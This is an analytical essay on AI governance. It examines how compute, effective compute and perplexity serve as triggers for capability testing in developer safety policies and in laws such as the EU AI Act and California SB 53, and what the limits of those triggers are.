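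These changes offer less protection against someone who wants help with one weapon, because that person can concentrate a large budget on a few tasks, which makes more models capable enough to help. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. At the published rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute, it would need about 16,000 times more. It is more doubtful whether any exchange rate holds over three orders of magnitude of training compute. Ord acknowledges that current techniques often reach a plateau, although he expects developers to find ways to raise it.

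Using inference during training could remove the extra computation that long reasoning requires at the time of use. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A search through possible moves improved the network's play, and DeepMind trained the network to imitate the result. The final version was rated 5,185 with search. Without search, it was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional player. AlphaGo Lee, the earlier system that beat the champion Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739.

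This may not work as well for language models. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but many useful tasks have no reliable check, and Ord notes that no laboratory had yet shown comparable success with a language model. Ruiloba Portilla says smaller models and falling inference costs would make the process easier, but outsiders can't tell from public data whether developers are using it. If it works, a new model would score higher than an earlier one with similar pretraining compute when both use the same number of tokens, and outsiders might not learn of the change until release. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose the abilities of their internal models and their plans for improving them.

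### What a forecast has to fix in advance

A prediction that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks leaves too much open. If it fails, the forecaster can say that the testers should have allowed more tokens, and if it succeeds, a critic can say that they gave the model too much help. To avoid this, the forecaster has to state beforehand:

- the number of tokens per attempt and the number of attempts
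- whether the model can start again after a failure and learns when it has succeeded
- the tools, software and information it receives, including any further training
- whether one success is enough or the model must succeed reliably

The right settings for compute and tools depend on whose abilities the forecast concerns. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift among developers from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. A forecast about a lone attacker might assume a few hundred dollars of inference compute and public tools, while one about a government might assume millions of dollars and private data.

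*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available to users and test dangerous capabilities at that budget. This would work for a model available only through its developer's service. Nobody can enforce such a limit on a model that anyone can download, so a forecast for an open model needs results at several budgets and an estimate of where performance levels off.

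The forecaster also has to choose between a budget in tokens and one in money. Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, so the same sum buys more use of an equally capable model each year. A fixed token budget makes models from different years easier to compare, but a fixed sum of money better reflects what an attacker could do.

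## Compute as a trigger in company policies and law

Since 2023, several AI companies and legislatures have used training compute as a trigger for their rules because they can establish it early, before testers have settled on tools, token budgets and numbers of attempts. A company that retests its models after every fourfold increase in compute assumes only that no alarming capability will appear before compute has quadrupled. A legislature that imposes duties only above 10^26 FLOP makes the much bolder assumption that models below that threshold don't need them.

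### Retesting after a set rise

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The time limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. In 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

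Anthropic's original policy also had a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of T, the tests have to give a warning at T/6. Suppose a model just below T/6 passes and the next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute. That test takes place at about two thirds of T, which leaves the developer a 1.5-fold margin in which to act.

Unlike the interval, the buffer requires a forecast. To set the alarm at T/6, a developer has to know what score a model gets with a sixth of the compute needed for a dangerous ability. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method predicts abilities that small models don't yet show, but in its best cases its predictions reached only a factor of four ahead in compute, and those were on harmless tests.

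Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict how large it should be. It instead asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results on the same tasks. This is unusually direct evidence that such predictions are difficult, because Anthropic had its own compute figures, losses and test results, which outsiders lack, and still did not think it could quantify the distance to a dangerous capability.

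Some critics thought the remaining rule was too loose. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one complained that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether the fourfold or six-month limit had passed, and wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. In the same discussion, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged that earlier tests had fallen well short of showing everything the models could do, but thought the models had been far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. That reasoning holds only while models remain far from the thresholds, and somebody has to estimate how far away they are.

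### How to measure effective compute

A developer that wants to apply a fourfold rule has to measure effective compute, which is harder than counting operations. One method is to fit a scaling law to models trained with an older recipe and work out how much compute that recipe would have needed to match the new model's loss. If the part of the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.18, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, then

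effective compute = C × (R_old / R_new)^(1/0.18)

C is the compute the new model actually used. R_old is how far above the floor the old recipe's loss would be with that compute, and R_new is how far above the floor the new model's loss is.

The exponent 1/0.18 is about 5.6, so small errors in the loss become large errors in the estimate of effective compute. For a model whose loss is 0.16 above the floor, as Chinchilla's is, a fourfold rise in effective compute lowers the loss by only 0.035. A developer that misjudged this drop by up to 0.01 could estimate the rise at anywhere from 2.6 to 6.4 times. The two published estimates of the floor differ by about 0.13. A developer with its own data and many training runs can probably do better, but it would still have trouble telling a fourfold rise from a threefold one.

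Reasoning training makes effective compute even harder to measure, because its benefits don't show up in pretraining loss. The developer has to convert test scores into compute, and the result depends on the test. By the rough conversions made earlier, reasoning training was equivalent to multiplying compute by several hundred on difficult science questions and by about 1 on multiple-choice questions about security. A company could therefore say that effective compute had risen a hundredfold or not at all. This may be why both companies added a limit based on time, which covers post-training improvements without requiring anyone to convert them into FLOP.

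### What replaced the multiples

The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

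Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows a similar change. The April 2026 version requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. A later version of the model needs another one if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgement that its risks were acceptable. To decide whether a model has changed that much, Google looks at its size, among other characteristics, and its results on general benchmarks. The rules for assessing risk set no compute interval. Google has kept a buffer in the form of alert thresholds, which should flag a dangerous capability before the next full assessment. It says it may adjust these thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up.

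The change may have made little difference to how often the companies test. If each year training compute grows fourfold and better methods make each FLOP three to six times as productive, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 24, so a fourfold rise takes five to seven months. Anthropic's schedule of testing every three to six months is at least as frequent.

When progress speeds up, a rule based on effective compute would automatically require more frequent tests, if the company could measure effective compute well enough. Under a rule based on the calendar, more frequent tests depend on Anthropic's own judgement that a new model is "significantly more capable". METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training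 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. At that pace, six months bring as much progress on such tasks as a year did before.

Effective compute still appears in Anthropic's policy as an illustration. One of the policy's capability thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which Anthropic defines partly as doubling the rate of progress. If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or about 81-fold growth. Anthropic wrote in the July 2026 changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

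### The numbers in law

Legislators have used plain FLOP rather than effective compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first threshold in October 2023. A year and a half later, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) traced how the idea had spread to Europe and to California, where Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill to use it. California enacted a different law, SB 53, in 2025.

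| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 operations | notify the government, report on the security of the model's parameters and share test results | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity | adopted in June 2024 |
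| California SB 1047, final version | more than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | the bill's safety duties would have applied | vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | transparency duties | enacted in 2025 |

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds is large in practice. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above the European threshold and well below the American one. The executive order mainly required companies to tell the government about their models, while the EU requires them to assess and reduce risks. The EU therefore has both the lower threshold and the heavier duties. One might have expected the reverse, since it is easier to justify covering more models when the duties are light. President Trump's revocation of the executive order is poor evidence about either threshold, because he revoked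 many of his predecessor's orders at the same time.

A threshold also needs a rule for which compute to count. The EU Act's Recital 111, an explanatory passage, includes compute for everything intended to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler objected in 2024 that scaling laws describe only pretraining compute, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often for repeated recounting to be practical.

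The second of these arguments has become much less convincing. Reflection AI's Beam took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, a third of the EU threshold, and its main reinforcement learning run then took a little over twice as much chip time. If the chips had worked at the same rate in both stages, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. They probably did fewer useful operations per hour during reinforcement learning, which would put Beam below the threshold, but nobody could tell whether it was from the pretraining figure alone.

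The first argument has held up better. Shen and colleagues used pretraining loss and reinforcement learning compute as separate inputs in their chess forecasts, which doesn't support adding pretraining and reinforcement learning FLOP together. European legislators were right to count post-training compute, but their single total is a better measure of a project's size than of its likely result.

The same problem is more acute for modified models. SB 1047 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a relative threshold as a rough test. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

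Both rules would miss some of the largest changes in ability that researchers have measured. The reinforcement learning that more than quadrupled DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition, to 71 per cent, probably used 1 or 2 per cent of its base model's pretraining compute. An outside company could make a comparable change to an open model and stay far below the one-third threshold. That threshold spares the thousands of people who make small, harmless adjustments, which was presumably its main aim, but a modification that uses little compute can still greatly change a model's abilities.

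### Why a fixed number ages

Better algorithms, data and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Estimates of the gain, including those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, run from about 3 to 6 times a year, with wide margins of error. If the gain is a factor of g each year, a result that takes C0 today will take

C(t) = C0 / g^t

after t years. A result that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years at a threefold annual gain, and 2.8 × 10^24 at a sixfold one. The first of these would still be just above the EU threshold, while the second would be well below it. At the sixfold rate, an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP comes within reach of models under 10^25 after about 15 months. At the threefold rate it takes about 25 months.

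These rates are averages over general tests. Researchers have not measured how quickly the compute needed for a network attack or for help with a pathogen is falling. Reasoning training helps much more on some tests than on others, which suggests that the two rates could be very different.

Developers keep training with more compute. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, it goes from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more companies, including some whose models are well behind the leaders'. It also excludes models with abilities that once required compute above the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while evidence that models just above it are harmless and the growing burden on smaller companies are reasons to raise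 it. The two also say the threshold should depend on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack. Pistillo and colleagues want every threshold to come with a procedure for updating it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the largest developers to reach a dangerous ability first and others to follow as it becomes cheaper. They argue that greater efficiency lets more developers afford to reach a given ability, and also lets the developers with the most compute go further.

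A fixed threshold is therefore useful for only a limited time for each ability. At first, only a few companies can build a model with the ability, and all of them are above the threshold. The regulator has that period, perhaps one to two years on the figures above, to find out about the ability and prepare for its spread. Distillation could make the period much shorter, because a company that distills a leading model doesn't have to wait for better training methods.

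### A filter or a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. Training compute is known before a run and costs little to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Runs that use a lot of compute are also expensive, so a threshold does not affect most universities and small firms. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. To reach 10^25 operations, a developer would need about 5,300 of them running at that speed for ten weeks, which is hard to do cheaply or unnoticed.

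They want regulators to use the compute threshold to decide which models to examine, and then to use tests of each model to decide what safeguards it needs. They don't claim that compute measures danger, but they would accept precautions based on compute alone if developers could remove them after showing they were unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues take much the same position, calling the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

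The best-known critic is the AI researcher Sara Hooker. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions in her 2024 paper whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. They reply that she pays too little attention to the purpose of thresholds and to how existing laws use them.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the claims are separated. Hooker's criticism is right about any rule that treats compute as a measure of risk, and evidence since 2024 has strengthened it. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved ten hacking challenges and Llama 3.1 405B solved one. Yet Llama's pretraining took almost four times the compute in the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-R1 is well below the threshold at between 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even with a generous allowance for its reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models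 used identical compute but differed in their knowledge of biology. No change to the threshold would rank either pair correctly by risk.

Compute can still be useful as a first filter that is easy to apply. A doctor may use age to decide whom to invite for cancer screening, even though age can't diagnose cancer. Such a filter is useful if the group it selects contains most of the cases and is small enough to examine properly. Correlations across a wide range of models, such as those between compute and scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, are good enough for this, even though they don't hold among models of similar strength.

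But a filter fails if it misses too many of the cases it is meant to find. Using compute only as a filter makes it acceptable to include harmless models, since they merely undergo some unnecessary tests, but dangerous models below the threshold still go unexamined. A filter based on 10^25 FLOP alone would have missed DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of its time.

How much such a miss matters depends on the regulator's goal. Compute is a reasonable filter for detecting when any model first gains a dangerous ability, because the leading developers are likely to get there first and they train with far more than 10^25 FLOP. It is a much weaker filter for stopping the ability from spreading, because the models through which it spreads will often be smaller, later and derived from other developers' models. Some will also make up for a smaller training run with more inference compute,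 which training thresholds don't count.

Besides using compute as a filter, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat it as an indicator of how much risk a system poses, for example when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm. Compute has some merit as evidence of what a developer should have foreseen, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has reason to expect a powerful one and can afford to test it. But all of Hooker's objections apply to using compute as evidence of how dangerous the model is, and courts would do better to use test results for that.

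To catch models that a compute threshold misses, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with other measures. A regulator could also include any model that passes a capability test or has a very large number of users. These additions would catch some of the missed models, but capability tests work only after training and user counts only after release. They therefore lack the main advantage of compute, which can be known before training.

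### Thresholds based on loss

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing superintelligence, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. In September 2026, OpenAI was looking for other triggers and proposed making safety cases (structured arguments that the risks are acceptable) a condition for continuing frontier reinforcement learning. A threshold based on pretraining compute would not cover this stage of training.

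At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI favours defining the thresholds by perplexity combined with other tests, and calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki called on developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

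Perplexity is loss in another form:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A perplexity threshold uses the model's loss directly instead of predicting it from compute, so it does not become outdated as training methods improve. If a better method reaches the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, the model still crosses the threshold.

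Ability must still be inferred from loss, and small errors in loss can matter. Chinchilla and Gopher differ by more than seven points on MMLU but by under 3 per cent in perplexity, according to the refitted formula. Average loss over general text would also miss a narrow skill, such as knowledge of pathogens. Missing narrow skills matters less in OpenAI's proposal than it would in a rule about weapons, because OpenAI wants the first threshold to concern whether developers can still monitor their models. OpenAI says that monitoring has become harder as models have become more capable in general.

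Pachocki also concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI has published its own progress on the measure, but it calculated the values on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, whereas a company that rents out chips could confirm a FLOP count.

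Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants thresholds based on capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. WPXI quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

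A regulator could block deployment based on tests alone. Blocking training is harder, because the regulator would have to test the model repeatedly during the run or forecast its abilities before training starts. Pretraining loss would be available throughout the run, and developers' figures would be comparable if they all measured loss per byte on the same text and none had trained on it. The regulator still could not tell from the loss how much the model would improve during the reinforcement learning that follows.
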